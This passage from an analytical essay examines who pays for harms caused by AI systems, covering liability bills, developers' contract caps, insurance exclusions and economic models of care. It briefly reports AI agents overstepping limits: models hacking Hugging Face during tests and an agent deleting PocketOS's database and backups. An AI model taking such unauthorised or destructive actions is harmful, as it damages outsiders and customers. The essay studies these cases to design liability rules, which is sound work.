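The best objection is that the developer isn't always the party that could have prevented the harm. The car rental businesses that relied on PocketOS were outsiders in this sense, and the deletion was unintended. If the developer alone had to pay them, Anthropic would bear a loss that Railway could have prevented by delaying deletions, or PocketOS by storing its token more safely. How serious this is depends on whether the developer could recover part of the payment from the others. "Unintended" will also need a careful definition,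 because an agent can faithfully follow a reckless instruction and still do something nobody wanted.

### Hacking without a hacker

The attack on Hugging Face showed that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is poorly suited to hacking that no person intended. Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil, a law professor, warned that AI agents could commit acts that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

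Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to amend the law through the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Hawley announced on September 29, 2026. On the morning of October 1, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026) described the bill as upcoming. Later that day, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) described it as introduced. It has not become law.

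*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the most detailed account of the bill's terms. Someone who operates an agent would be liable if they knew that it would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Both could face criminal charges as well as civil claims, and Murphy said that executives might go to prison.

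Roll Call instead describes the developer's wrong as "reckless design". Recklessness means ignoring a known danger, while missing a danger one should have known about is only carelessness. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their ability to hack, so it could hardly deny knowing about that ability. Under either standard, a case against OpenAI would depend on its safeguards and on how it handled the earlier warnings.

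Several Republican senators objected that new rules could help China overtake the United States. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) quotes Senator Joni Ernst as saying that China would not pause if America did. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China, which tightly controls its internet, would let agents operate unchecked. The objection is stronger against a pause in development than against this bill, because disconnecting a hacking test from the internet takes a developer very little time.

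Criminal penalties for carelessness are a more serious worry. A rich company can absorb a fine, while an executive sentenced to prison has to serve the time personally. But an engineer who could go to prison over a badly configured test might prefer not to run it, and the company would then know less about its model. Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified at the hearing, urged senators to consider strict liability instead when agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure, which would avoid having to prove intent.

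The Trump administration prefers existing law. According to Stanciuc, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that making creators liable is the best guarantee of safety. This is close to what Hawley and Ohm want, but they disagree about whether present law would make anyone liable for an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

### A shield for developers

In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, proposed the clearest protection for developers. Her Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act would protect a developer from civil claims over an AI error if a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, was using the product to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish technical details of its model and tell professionals about its known limitations. The bill would not protect reckless or deliberate misconduct. It has not become law.

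One argument for shielding developers from liability is that they are attractive to sue. The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations* argues that claimants and regulators would pursue the AI provider because it is better known and seems able to pay, even when a user committed the violation and the provider merely failed to prevent it. It also quotes the economist Tyler Cowen's warning that full liability for all kinds of output would probably bankrupt AI providers. That risk is a reason to limit liability, but hardly a reason to remove it where the developer could have fixed the fault cheaply.

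Pre-empting state law is a less direct form of protection. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft that Trahan supported. The draft might have suspended rules such as California's, depending on how broadly Congress defined the laws it covered, but it would not have given developers immunity. Transformer reports that the three main bills under discussion in December, including Trahan's, would leave stronger state laws in place.

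The main objection to the RISE Act is that disclosing a weakness is much easier than fixing it. A legal publisher could warn lawyers that its assistant sometimes invents quotations, and a court would then have to dismiss a client's claim against the publisher. The lawyer would still be liable for failing to check the quotations, but the publisher would have even less reason to write a simple program that compares each one with the judgment.

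The shield would not have protected anyone in the original clinic case, because no doctor or nurse relayed the chatbot's answer to the patient. If a doctor had asked the same model about methotrexate and passed on its answer, the developer could have been immune. This distinction makes some sense, since a doctor is much more likely than a patient to notice that a daily dose is wrong. It makes less sense when the doctor has no practical way to check the answer.

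## Contracts and insurance: who finally pays

Laws and judgments determine whom a victim can collect from. The company that pays can then try to pass the loss on to a supplier or customer through a contract, or to an insurer that agreed to cover it. As a result, a firm that no court held responsible can end up paying.

### What developers promise businesses

A firm that builds on a model usually accepts the developer's standard terms. These normally include a *liability cap*, which limits how much one side can recover from the other, and *indemnities*, which are promises to cover another party's losses, such as the cost of a lawsuit by someone outside the contract.

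Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The limit applies to negligence and strict product liability as well as breach of contract, even if the harm was foreseeable. The terms also exclude claims for indirect losses, including lost profits and lost data, so a customer that lost a database, as PocketOS did, might recover nothing. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, dates the version it captured in May 2026 to June 17, 2025.

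OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement has the same 12-month limit but lifts it for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. A version dated January 2026 keeps the limit, according to ConductAtlas. Anthropic's terms make no such exception. But California law governs those terms for American customers, and it doesn't let a company limit its liability for deliberate harm.

Anthropic and OpenAI both make the customer responsible for checking what the model writes. Anthropic's customers must also tell their users not to rely on factual claims without checking them. *Service terms* (2026), which OpenAI updated on November 13, adds that OpenAI's services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, and that customers are responsible for what the company's agents do on their behalf.

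The developers promise to cover their customers against some outsiders' claims, but only those over intellectual property, for instance when a newspaper alleges that a model copied its articles. The promise would not cover a clinic whose chatbot gave a wrong dose. OpenAI's copyright cover also excludes output that the customer modified or combined with other companies' products, which integrators routinely do.

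Customers promise more in return. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, a customer must cover OpenAI's losses from any third party's claim related to the customer's application, and the cap doesn't apply to this promise. So if the patient in the clinic case sued the developer, the software firm might have to cover the developer's losses. The firm would have a defence if the developer had been careless, because courts often hesitate to read such a general promise as covering the protected company's own carelessness. Anthropic's equivalent looks narrower, but it includes claims "related to" what users type into the model, which could cover any wrong answer the model gives to a user's question.

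### What individual users agree to

OpenAI drew its misuse defence in *Raine* from its consumer terms. Its *Terms of Use* (2026) also state that users rely on output at their sole risk, and limit what OpenAI owes them. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) set a lower limit for most paying users, and Google (2026) sets a slightly higher minimum in its general terms, which cover Search.

| Terms | Date | Most the developer owes | Whose claims the customer must cover |
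|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, business | June 2025 | 12 months' fees | Outsiders' claims over inputs or prohibited uses |
| OpenAI, business | May 2025 | 12 months' payments, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Outsiders' claims over the customer's application, content or breach of the agreement |
| Anthropic, consumer | October 2025 | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | Almost any claim related to the user's use |
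| OpenAI, consumer | January 2026 | 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | For organisations only, outsiders' claims over their use |
| Google, consumer | July 2026 | 12 months' fees or $200, whichever is greater, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | For organisations only, outsiders' claims over unlawful use or breach of the terms |

Someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240 from OpenAI and $120 from Anthropic. All these limits apply only as far as the law allows, and many courts would refuse to enforce a $100 limit against someone with a serious injury.

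A cap also binds only the people who agreed to it. The patient in the clinic case never accepted the developer's terms, so they don't limit what she could claim from the developer. The cap matters when one company in the chain tries to recover money from another.

### A $2 million judgment and a $60,000 cap

Suppose a court orders a hospital to pay a patient $2 million because its chatbot gave dangerous advice. The hospital's contract caps the supplier's liability at 12 months' fees, which came to $60,000. If the supplier is also the chatbot's developer, the hospital can recover at most 3% of what it paid.

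If the supplier is an integrator, even less of the loss reaches the developer. Suppose the integrator pays the developer $12,000 a year for access to the model, under the same kind of cap. The integrator owes the hospital up to $60,000 and can recover up to $12,000 from the developer, or at most 0.6% of the loss. The table also shows what happens if the patient sues the developer instead and the integrator has promised to cover claims over its application.

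| Situation | Hospital bears | Integrator bears | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital pays the patient, having bought directly from the developer | $1,940,000 | No integrator | $60,000 |
| Hospital pays the patient, having bought from the integrator | $1,940,000 | $48,000 | $12,000 |
| Developer pays the patient and the integrator keeps its promise | $0 | $2,000,000 | $0 |
| Developer pays the patient, but the integrator has only $300,000 | $0 | $300,000 | $1,700,000 |

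The developer's shares in the first two rows are the most it could owe. The hospital would still have to prove that its supplier broke the contract or committed some other wrong, and the supplier could argue that the payment to the patient was an indirect loss, which the terms exclude altogether. The party that could change the model bears most of the loss only in the last row, because another firm has run out of money.

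Suppose ten hospitals a year have such an accident, all because of a fault that the developer could fix for $3 million. The accidents cost $20 million in total, so the fix is well worth making. But if each hospital bought directly from the developer, the developer would owe them only $600,000 in total. If all ten then cancelled their contracts, it would lose another $600,000 in annual revenue. A developer that considered only these costs over one year would leave the fault in place. The developer might still fix the fault to avoid bad publicity or direct lawsuits from patients.

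There is still a reasonable case for liability caps. A developer that receives $60,000 from a customer may not know whether the customer is writing advertisements or advising patients, but the customer knows and can add a filter, hire a reviewer or buy insurance. Without a cap, the developer would have to charge advertisers for part of the hospitals' risk or investigate every customer. This argument is strongest for risks that come from the customer's use and much weaker for a fault in the model that the developer has already found.

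### The argument from bargaining

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase made the classic argument that private bargains can correct a legal rule that puts liability in the wrong place. One of his examples was a rancher whose cattle trample a neighbour's crops. If the two can bargain without cost, and a fence is cheaper than the damage, the fence will be built whether or not the law makes the rancher liable, though the law affects who pays for it.

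The same reasoning applies to the medicines filter from the clinic case, which costs the software firm $5,000 and prevents an expected loss of $10,000. If the law makes the firm liable, the firm installs the filter. If the clinic is liable instead, it offers the firm, say, $7,000 to install it, and both come out ahead. On this view, a liability cap is one term of a bargain, which the customer accepts in return for a lower price.

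Copyright indemnities are good evidence that AI developers will agree to take on their customers' legal risk without a law requiring it. In 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced one when business customers were worried about lawsuits over training data. The developers were the right parties to carry that risk because they had chosen the data.

Customers have had much less success getting developers to accept liability for physical injuries and other accidents, partly because of standard terms. A large bank can negotiate a higher cap on the developer's liability, but a developer won't send a lawyer to bargain with a clinic that spends $200 a month. The clinic can't easily go elsewhere if the other developers have similar caps. Customers could still force better terms by comparing contracts before they buy, as they apparently did over copyright, but few small firms read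 a contract to see how it treats accidents they don't expect.

Outsiders are a more serious problem for Coase's argument. The patient would gain most from the filter but takes no part in the bargain between the clinic and the software firm. If only one in three injured patients ever claims, the two companies expect to pay $3,333 between them, not $10,000. Neither would then spend $5,000 on the filter, however well or cheaply they negotiated.

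Both sides may also lack information they need to bargain. The clinic didn't know the developer's test results, so it had no reason to pay extra for a safer model. The developer may not know which customers are dangerous. Suppose 90 customers each have an expected loss of $1,000 and ten have one of $91,000. The average is $10,000, but if the developer offered uncapped liability at that price, the 90 safer customers would refuse, leaving it with the ten expected to cost it $91,000 each.

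Finally, a contract can't make a company pay more than it has. The integrator in the last row of the table had $300,000 and promised to cover $2 million. Bankruptcy would limit its loss to the $300,000, so promising more added little to its risk. A larger promise would not have protected anyone, but an insurance policy might have.

### Silent cover and the new exclusions

Most companies' insurance policies were written before insurers thought much about AI. A general liability policy covers injuries and property damage, a professional liability policy covers bad advice or work, and a cyber policy covers losses such as hacking. If a policy neither mentions nor excludes AI, insurers call this *silent coverage*. The insurer may have to pay for an AI accident even though it never charged for the risk.

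*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) finds that such policies carry most of the risk from AI agents. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which stands to gain if the market for AI insurance grows, though the co-authors include staff of established insurers, universities, OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper cites surveys in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The gap suggests complacency, but the surveys put different questions to different groups, and a company can manage a simple chatbot well without being ready for agents.

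Insurers have responded by excluding AI from some policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. One version removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and claims such as defamation. Another removes cover only for claims such as defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of professional and management policy.

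Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that by November, AI exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies. Erin Kenneally, whose company wants to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI, says that most companies haven't bought AI-specific policies and that insurers are excluding AI faster than they are adding coverage for it (quoted in Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*).

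Most insurers' policies still don't address AI explicitly, and the market has no clear standard, according to a September report described in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). A clinic could have one policy that excludes AI, another that doesn't mention it and a third whose insurer thinks the second insurer should pay. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new exclusions because companies already use AI to draft marketing and screen job applicants. If a receptionist copies a wrong dose from a chatbot into an email and a patient is injured, the insurer could treat the injury as an AI claim, while the clinic could call it an ordinary clerical error.

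The risk of many policyholders claiming at once gives insurers a better reason for caution than AI's unfamiliarity. Suppose 10,000 policyholders each have a 1% chance of a $100,000 loss in a year. If the accidents are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million and will rarely pay more than $13 million. But if all the policyholders use the same model and an update introduces a fault, they could all claim at once, for a total of $1 billion. Trout and colleagues, who report that three developers supply the models for over 80% of deployments, recommend that insurers exclude losses from such upstream failures for now. This would leave deployers uninsured against the faults they are least able to fix.

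### New policies and what underwriters check

A few firms now sell insurance designed for AI. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began offering a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's, that pays when an AI system performs worse than it did in initial tests. The policy protects a customer whose chatbot gets worse, but it might never pay out for a chatbot that has given dangerous answers at the same rate since the first day.

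The San Francisco start-up Harbor raised $10 million for a different approach, described in Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). It plans to monitor every AI agent a client runs, block harmful actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money. A company like this could have stopped the deletion at PocketOS if its software had recognised the command. It would also have a strong reason to keep improving that software, because it would pay for whatever the software missed.

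Underwriters can't rely on past claims for AI as they do for house fires. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of tasks an AI agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, so a three-year record of losses mostly covers systems no longer in use. Ordinary security questionnaires may not help much either. Kenneally says standard cyber controls made no difference in 92% of AI incidents.

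Trout and colleagues instead want insurers to test the system directly, including by hiring people to attack it, and to ask what safeguards the customer has and how well its staff understand AI. Test scores would help set the premium. They also want insurers to recognise audits against agreed safety standards, and point to Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to address the new dangers of electricity. These are mostly proposals, and their report describes the AI policies now on sale as early and inconsistent.

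### Whether premiums reward safer conduct

Most companies don't yet pay lower premiums for using AI more safely. Suppose the medicines filter costs the software firm $5,000, and an insurer would charge the firm $18,000 a year without the filter and $10,000 with it. The $8,000 saving would more than cover the filter in the first year. Under silent coverage, the insurer never asks about the filter and charges the same either way, so the firm would save nothing on its insurance by buying it.

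An insurance exclusion gives a strong reason to be careful to a solvent company, which must then pay for its own accidents. It gives little reason to a firm that would go bankrupt anyway, and it can leave the patient with nobody to collect from. Unless the law makes insurance compulsory, the riskiest small firms can go without it.

The new policies could do better, since their sellers at least examine the AI system before setting a price. But there appear to be no public data on how much less a careful customer pays, or whether insured systems cause fewer accidents. Trout and colleagues call the risk from AI agents largely unpriced. They think policies covering billions of dollars are possible by 2030 only if insurers share data and agree on standards.

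Even a well-priced policy for the hospital would put little direct pressure on the developer. An insurer that pays the $2 million judgment can generally take over the hospital's claim against its supplier, but the $60,000 cap still applies. The insurer could put indirect pressure on the developer by charging hospitals less if they chose a model with a better safety record. If premiums differed by $20,000 a year on a $60,000 contract, a developer with a dangerous model would have to cut its price by a third to compete.

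## Which rules lead the able party to prevent harm

Contracts and insurance determine who finally bears a loss, but that party may have had no way to prevent the harm. The table shows who could have prevented the harm and who has paid in eleven of the cases covered so far. Who could have prevented it at little expense is a matter of judgement, and in the pending and settled cases that judgement depends on allegations that no court has tested.

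| Harm | Who could probably have prevented it cheaply | Whom claims, charges or headlines named | Who has paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card Sound Road crash | The driver in the last seconds, Tesla in the months before | Tesla and the driver | The driver settled; Tesla owes $243 million and has appealed |
| Tempe crash | Uber and its test driver | Uber and its test driver | Uber settled; the driver received probation |
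| Wrong refund advice (*Moffatt*) | Air Canada | Air Canada | Air Canada |
| False summary of a Munich shop | Google | Google | Nobody; the publishers asked only for an injunction |
| False accusation against Walters | OpenAI, or the journalist, who did check | OpenAI | Nobody; Walters had no loss |
| Invented citations | The lawyer, or the toolmaker for false quotations | The lawyer | The lawyer |
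| Rejections through Workday | Workday for biased scoring, employers for their own criteria | Workday | Nobody yet |
| Sewell Setzer's death | Character Technologies | Character Technologies and Google | Both settled |
| Adam Raine's death | OpenAI | OpenAI and its chief executive | Nobody yet |
| PocketOS deletion | Railway or PocketOS | Mainly Anthropic's and Cursor's products | No known payment |
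| Hugging Face attack | OpenAI | OpenAI | Nobody yet |

Lawsuits and prosecutions nearly always reached somebody who could have prevented the harm. Headline writers can name a company because readers know it, without having to connect it to the injury as a claimant's lawyer must. The clearest mismatch in the table is in the PocketOS headlines, which left out Railway. Most of the famous defendants ran their own products, so suing them does not by itself show bias toward well-known brands.

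The companies not held responsible are mostly the less visible ones. Mobley sued none of the employers, courts fined lawyers but not the makers of their research tools, and no independent integrator is known to have paid for any of these harms. In Tempe, however, prosecutors charged the well-known company's test driver but not the company.

Eleven well-known cases are not a fair sample, since a clinic and a small software firm, for example, would probably settle a dispute privately. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) argues that American courts are converging on the view that AI companies are responsible for what their systems do, but the table gives this only limited support. The paper describes *Mobley* as a finding of liability, but the judge only let the claim proceed, and *Garcia* settled before trial.

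### A worked example

Suppose an AI product has a 10% chance each year of causing an accident that costs an outsider $1 million. The expected harm is $100,000 a year. The developer, the deployer and the user can each take one precaution:

| Party | Yearly cost of the precaution | Cut in the chance of an accident | Expected harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $22,000 | 4 percentage points | $40,000 |
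| Deployer | $12,000 | 3 points | $30,000 |
| User | $5,000 | 0.4 points | $4,000 |

The total cost to everyone is the money spent on precautions plus the expected harm that remains. It is $100,000 if nobody takes precautions, $82,000 if only the developer or only the deployer does, and $64,000 if both do. If the user does too, the total rises to $65,000, because the user's precautions cost more than the expected harm they prevent.

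The deployer pays less than the developer for each point of risk it removes, but the best result requires both to act, so looking for a single cheapest cost avoider doesn't help here. The next table shows what each party would do if it cared only about its own costs and could not bargain with the others.

| Rule | Who takes care | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is liable | Nobody | $100,000 |
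| Each party pays a third of any loss | Nobody | $100,000 |
| The user pays everything | Nobody | $100,000 |
| The developer pays everything | Developer | $82,000 |
| The deployer pays everything | Deployer | $82,000 |
| Negligence with correct standards | Developer and deployer | $64,000 |

Splitting liability into equal thirds gives neither the developer nor the deployer a financial reason to prevent harm, though it sounds fair. The developer would spend $22,000 on a precaution to save $13,333, its third of the $40,000 in harm prevented, and the deployer would spend $12,000 to save $10,000.

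Under a negligence rule, a court that knew these figures would require care from the developer and the deployer but not from the user. If the developer takes care and the deployer doesn't, the deployer is the only party at fault and can expect to pay 6% of $1 million, or $60,000. It can avoid that liability by spending $12,000 on care. A careless developer facing a careful deployer would expect to pay $70,000, which it can avoid by spending $22,000. If both were careless and split the loss equally, each would expect to pay $50,000, so either would do better by taking care.

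### When victims don't name the deployer

This result depends on the victim finding the careless party. Suppose the developer takes care, but victims only sometimes discover who the deployer was. If they identify the deployer half the time, a careless deployer expects to pay $30,000, so it still prefers to spend $12,000 on care. If they identify it less than 20% of the time, it expects to pay less than $12,000, so it doesn't take care.

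Under strict liability, the deployer's incentive to take care is lost more easily when victims might not name it. A careful deployer would still pay for the accidents that remain, so care saves it only $30,000 in expected payments, even if victims always name it. It would stop taking care if its chance of being named fell below 40%.

When victims sue a famous developer but not the deployer, prevention suffers because the deployer can be careless without paying damages. Suing the developer too often does less harm. Under a negligence rule that works properly, a careful developer pays only its legal costs, however often victims sue it.

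Other gaps in the system have the same effect, and their effects multiply. Suppose victims name the careless deployer 70% of the time, prove its carelessness in 60% of those cases, and persuade the jury to give it 45% of the fault under several liability. The deployer then pays about 19% of the harm it should answer for, or $11,340 a year, so it saves money by not spending $12,000 on precautions. A lack of assets also discourages precautions, since a careless deployer that owns less than $200,000 would rather risk bankruptcy than spend the $12,000.

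### Why sharing a loss weakens the reason to prevent it

Equal thirds create a version of a problem that economists know from the workplace. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) studies people who share what they produce together and are therefore tempted to leave the work to others. As the economist Rasmusen explains, someone who shirks keeps the whole benefit of working less, while everyone shares the cost. Similarly, a developer that skips a safety test keeps all the money it saves and bears only part of the added risk.

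In the worked example, unequal shares can work better than equal ones, but only within a narrow range. The developer must bear at least 55% of any loss for its precaution to be worthwhile, and the deployer must bear at least 40%. A fixed split works if the developer bears between 55% and 60% and the deployer bears the rest. If the user bears more than 5%, no split works. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, jurors usually assigned shares more than ten percentage points apart to parties they had judged identically, so a real jury could easily miss a five-point range.

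If the parties could increase their care a little at a time, no fixed split of the loss would lead all of them to take enough care. A developer that bears 60% of the loss would not spend another dollar on care that saved the group $1.50, because its own share of the saving would be only 90 cents.

Holmstrom's solution is to let the total payments differ from the amount being shared. For example, a court could make the developer and the deployer each pay the full $1 million, with $1 million going to the victim and $1 million to the state. Each company would then face the whole cost of its own carelessness. But an accident would cost the companies $2 million in total, so they might withdraw a useful product or pay the victim privately to stay out of court. Under a negligence rule, the payments can instead total less than the loss, because parties that have all taken care pay nothing and the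 victim bears the loss.

In *Joint Tortfeasors*, Kornhauser and Revesz (1998) apply similar reasoning to two companies that dump waste at the same site. Under negligence with joint and several liability, both companies meet a correctly set standard of care. Under several liability, a careless company may pay only for its share of the waste. The victim can't recover the rest if the other company was careful and owes nothing, so the careless company doesn't pay for all the damage it added. Strict liability leads to too much dumping under either rule, even if both companies can pay, because each barrel one company adds also increases the other's bill.

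### Care, use and misuse

Even if everyone involved is careful, a product can cause too much harm because too much of it is supplied. Suppose a chatbot is worth $50,000 a year to the companies that provide it. Under a negligence rule, they spend $34,000 on care, pay no damages and profit by $16,000. But the expected harm to outsiders is still $30,000, so the chatbot costs society $14,000 more than it is worth. If the companies had to pay for that harm too, they would switch the chatbot off.

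Shavell (2005) explains in *Liability for Accidents* that negligence and strict liability differ mainly in whether they control how much of a risky activity people do. When only the injurer can affect the risk, negligence can produce the right amount of care but too much of the activity, while strict liability can control both. When victims also affect the risk, no rule based only on the parties' care works perfectly, because controlling how much each side engages in its activity would require making both bear the whole loss.

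The difference matters most when the victim is not a customer. Shavell shows that customers who know how dangerous each company's product is will pay less for a risky one, which gives the company a reason to make it safer even without a lawsuit. Few customers know that much about a chatbot, and Hugging Face, which the tests harmed, was not a customer.

In *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (2005), Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier find that users who can pay for the harm they cause by misusing a product should be liable, and the manufacturer should not. If users have too little money, the best rule in their simplest case is for the manufacturer to pay whatever the user can't. Under that rule, if a person with $50,000 caused $1 million of harm with an AI agent, the developer would owe $950,000.

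Making the developer pay the damages a user can't afford gives it a reason to make misuse harder, but also raises the price for careful users. Hay and Spier find that this rule can work badly when users differ in wealth or in how likely they are to cause harm. A developer would owe little for a rich company's misuse and almost everything for a teenager's, but extra safeguards may not do the most good where the developer owes the most.

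### Strict liability for developers

The law professor Gabriel Weil wants the companies that build the most powerful models to pay for the harm they cause even if they took reasonable care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares their work to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. American law already imposes strict liability for these activities because they are uncommon and can cause great harm even when people are careful.

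The best argument for strict liability is that a court can require only the precautions it can observe and evaluate. It can check whether a developer tested its model, but it can't easily check whether the staff read the results carefully enough. Shavell points out that strict liability gives the injurer a reason to take even precautions that a court would never see. The victim still has to prove what caused the harm.

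*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Weil, proposes adding punitive damages for the risk of disasters too large to insure or compensate. Weil argues that the threat of having to pay after such a disaster deters little because compensation would not be feasible, so a court would charge for part of that risk when a smaller accident happens. If a contained accident revealed a one-in-1,000 chance of a $10 billion disaster, the punitive damages would be $10 million. But nobody could check that probability, and an estimate ten times too high would raise the damages to $100 million.

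If only the developer pays, the deployer has no reason to act, and the total cost in the worked example stays at $82,000. The developer can partly solve this by requiring its customers to add safeguards and cutting off those that refuse. This works better when the safeguard is a filter the developer can test remotely than when it depends on a receptionist heeding a warning.

This rule is harder to apply to open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to run or alter and can't recall later. A commercial developer could add its $82,000 of care and expected liability to its price, and a customer who gains $200,000 a year from the product would still buy it. A developer who gives a model away has no price to raise, so strict liability might end releases that benefit many people.

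One reply is to judge such developers by what they tested and disclosed before release, and to hold whoever alters or deploys the model responsible for later choices. Hilbert supports this shift in responsibility when users have adequate warnings. But if anyone can remove a safeguard for less than a dollar, the developer can foresee that someone will. Deciding carefully whether to publish is then the developer's most important precaution, and a warning is a poor substitute for it.

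Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should mostly fill gaps until regulators act. Weil (2024) replies to them in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. Their view is easier to accept for dangers that a regulator can describe in advance, such as leaving a hacking test connected to the internet. Liability is more useful for precautions that only the developer knows how to take.

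### Making the deployer pay first

A deployer usually knows what its AI system is for, sees what the system does and can turn it off. The victim can also find the deployer easily. These were good reasons to hold Air Canada responsible for its chatbot, and they apply to the clinic in the methotrexate case.

The rule works less well when the fault lies in the model. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that some safeguards, such as stopping an agent from producing prohibited content, are more reliable when the model's developer builds them in than when each customer adds its own. If only deployers pay, a developer will fix the model only if its customers demand it.

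*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how strong that demand would be. In one example, competing travel agencies use the same model for their chatbots and lose money when it gives unqualified legal advice about cancelled bookings. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety, then negotiates a fee with each agency. It earns higher fees from a safer model, so it has some reason to invest even though it pays for no accidents. But the agencies keep part of the benefit, so the developer may spend too little. Competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits.

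Tsoy also considers making the developer liable for accidents and finds much the same result, because the developer raises its fees to cover the payments. Moving liability between two companies that already bargain may therefore not change what they do. However, the model covers only everyday errors and assumes that the bargaining companies bear the cost of every accident. It does not cover injuries to outsiders whom neither company would otherwise pay.

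In Tsoy's model, minimum safety standards raise investment, although strict ones reduce profits and could drive the developer out of the market. A standard may therefore work better than waiting for deployers to complain when only the developer can fix a fault.

### Making the user pay first

Users should pay first when they deliberately cause harm, get around sensible safeguards or have accepted a professional duty to check the AI's output. A lawyer who files cases that an AI invented, for example, had a duty to check them. This rule also protects companies that sell general tools from paying for every crime someone commits with them.

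This rule works poorly for ordinary users. In the worked example, even a user who bears the whole loss would not spend $5,000 to avoid $4,000 of expected harm. Most users also could not pay $1 million, so a victim would collect little from them while both companies avoided liability.

Users could often be more careful, but that doesn't justify excusing everyone else. A user who pastes a password into an agent's instructions has been careless, and a company that lets the agent use that password to delete every backup may have been careless too. A negligence rule can hold both responsible.

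### Dividing payment by fault

Dividing liability by fault matches the common view that a company should pay only for its own wrongdoing. Colorado adopted this approach in a 2026 law. Nguyen and colleagues report that the law divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault in discrimination cases where automated systems materially influenced important decisions.

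When damages are divided by fault, as with any other division, each party pays for only part of the harm and has less reason to prevent it. Punitive damages can make up for this, as in *Benavides*, but a jury free to choose the amount can also set it too high.

Sharing liability makes more sense for accidents that happen despite everyone's care. *Sharing Residual Liability* finds that dividing such losses is sometimes better than placing them all on the cheapest cost avoider, such as when the parties are equally able to avoid the risk. The developer and the deployer might then each bear part of the $30,000 that remains after both have taken care, which would give each some reason to limit risky uses. Dividing the cost of carelessness is harder to defend, because each careless party can leave part of that cost to the others.

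Percentages can also help when nobody knows which company's product caused the harm. Suppose three companies sell voice cloning tools, with 45%, 35% and 20% of the market, and a fraudster's recording could have come from any of them. Courts traditionally require a probability above 50% that a company caused the harm, so none of the three would ever pay. Shavell explains that courts have sometimes made each company pay in proportion to the chance that it was responsible. But market share doesn't measure safety, so a company that blocks most fraud would pay as much per sale as one that blocks none.

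### Joint and several liability with recourse

Joint and several liability protects victims when one company can't pay, and it also gives a rich company a reason to check its partners. A developer that expects to pay an integrator's share of the damages if the integrator goes bankrupt would ask more questions before selling to it.

Joint and several liability doesn't always improve prevention. Suppose an alarm would cut the cost of an accident from $2 million to $1 million, and the company that could install it has assets of $700,000. Its equally responsible partner is bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, the company is liable for the whole cost, so it loses its $700,000 with or without the alarm. Under several liability, it is liable for only half, so it loses $700,000 without the alarm but $500,000 with it, and the alarm might be worth buying. Kornhauser and Revesz call this a "domino"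 effect, because one company's insolvency makes another act as if it were insolvent too. They conclude that neither rule is always better when companies may be unable to pay all they owe.

The rule also changes the incentive to settle. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of proving the model defective and an independent 50% chance of proving the clinic careless. Under joint and several liability, she recovers her full $1 million by proving either claim, so her expected recovery at trial is $750,000. Under several liability with equal shares, it is $500,000. Kornhauser and Revesz find that joint and several liability discourages settlement when the claims are independent. If both claims depend on the same question, such as whether the wrong dose caused her illness, joint and several liability can encourage settlement as long as litigation costs are low.

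Critics worry that jurors will invent a little fault so that a company able to pay has to do so. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether jurors change their findings after learning about legal thresholds that greatly affect who pays. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in a group that was not told about the thresholds. But one participant raised a company's share of fault from 10% to exactly 51%, the point at which it would owe everything, after assuming that the company had promised to keep data safe.

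Based on these results, Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. Their experiment is reassuring about thresholds in general but doesn't quite answer the critics, because participants never learned which parties could pay. A juror who knows that the user is penniless and the company is worth billions faces a stronger temptation.

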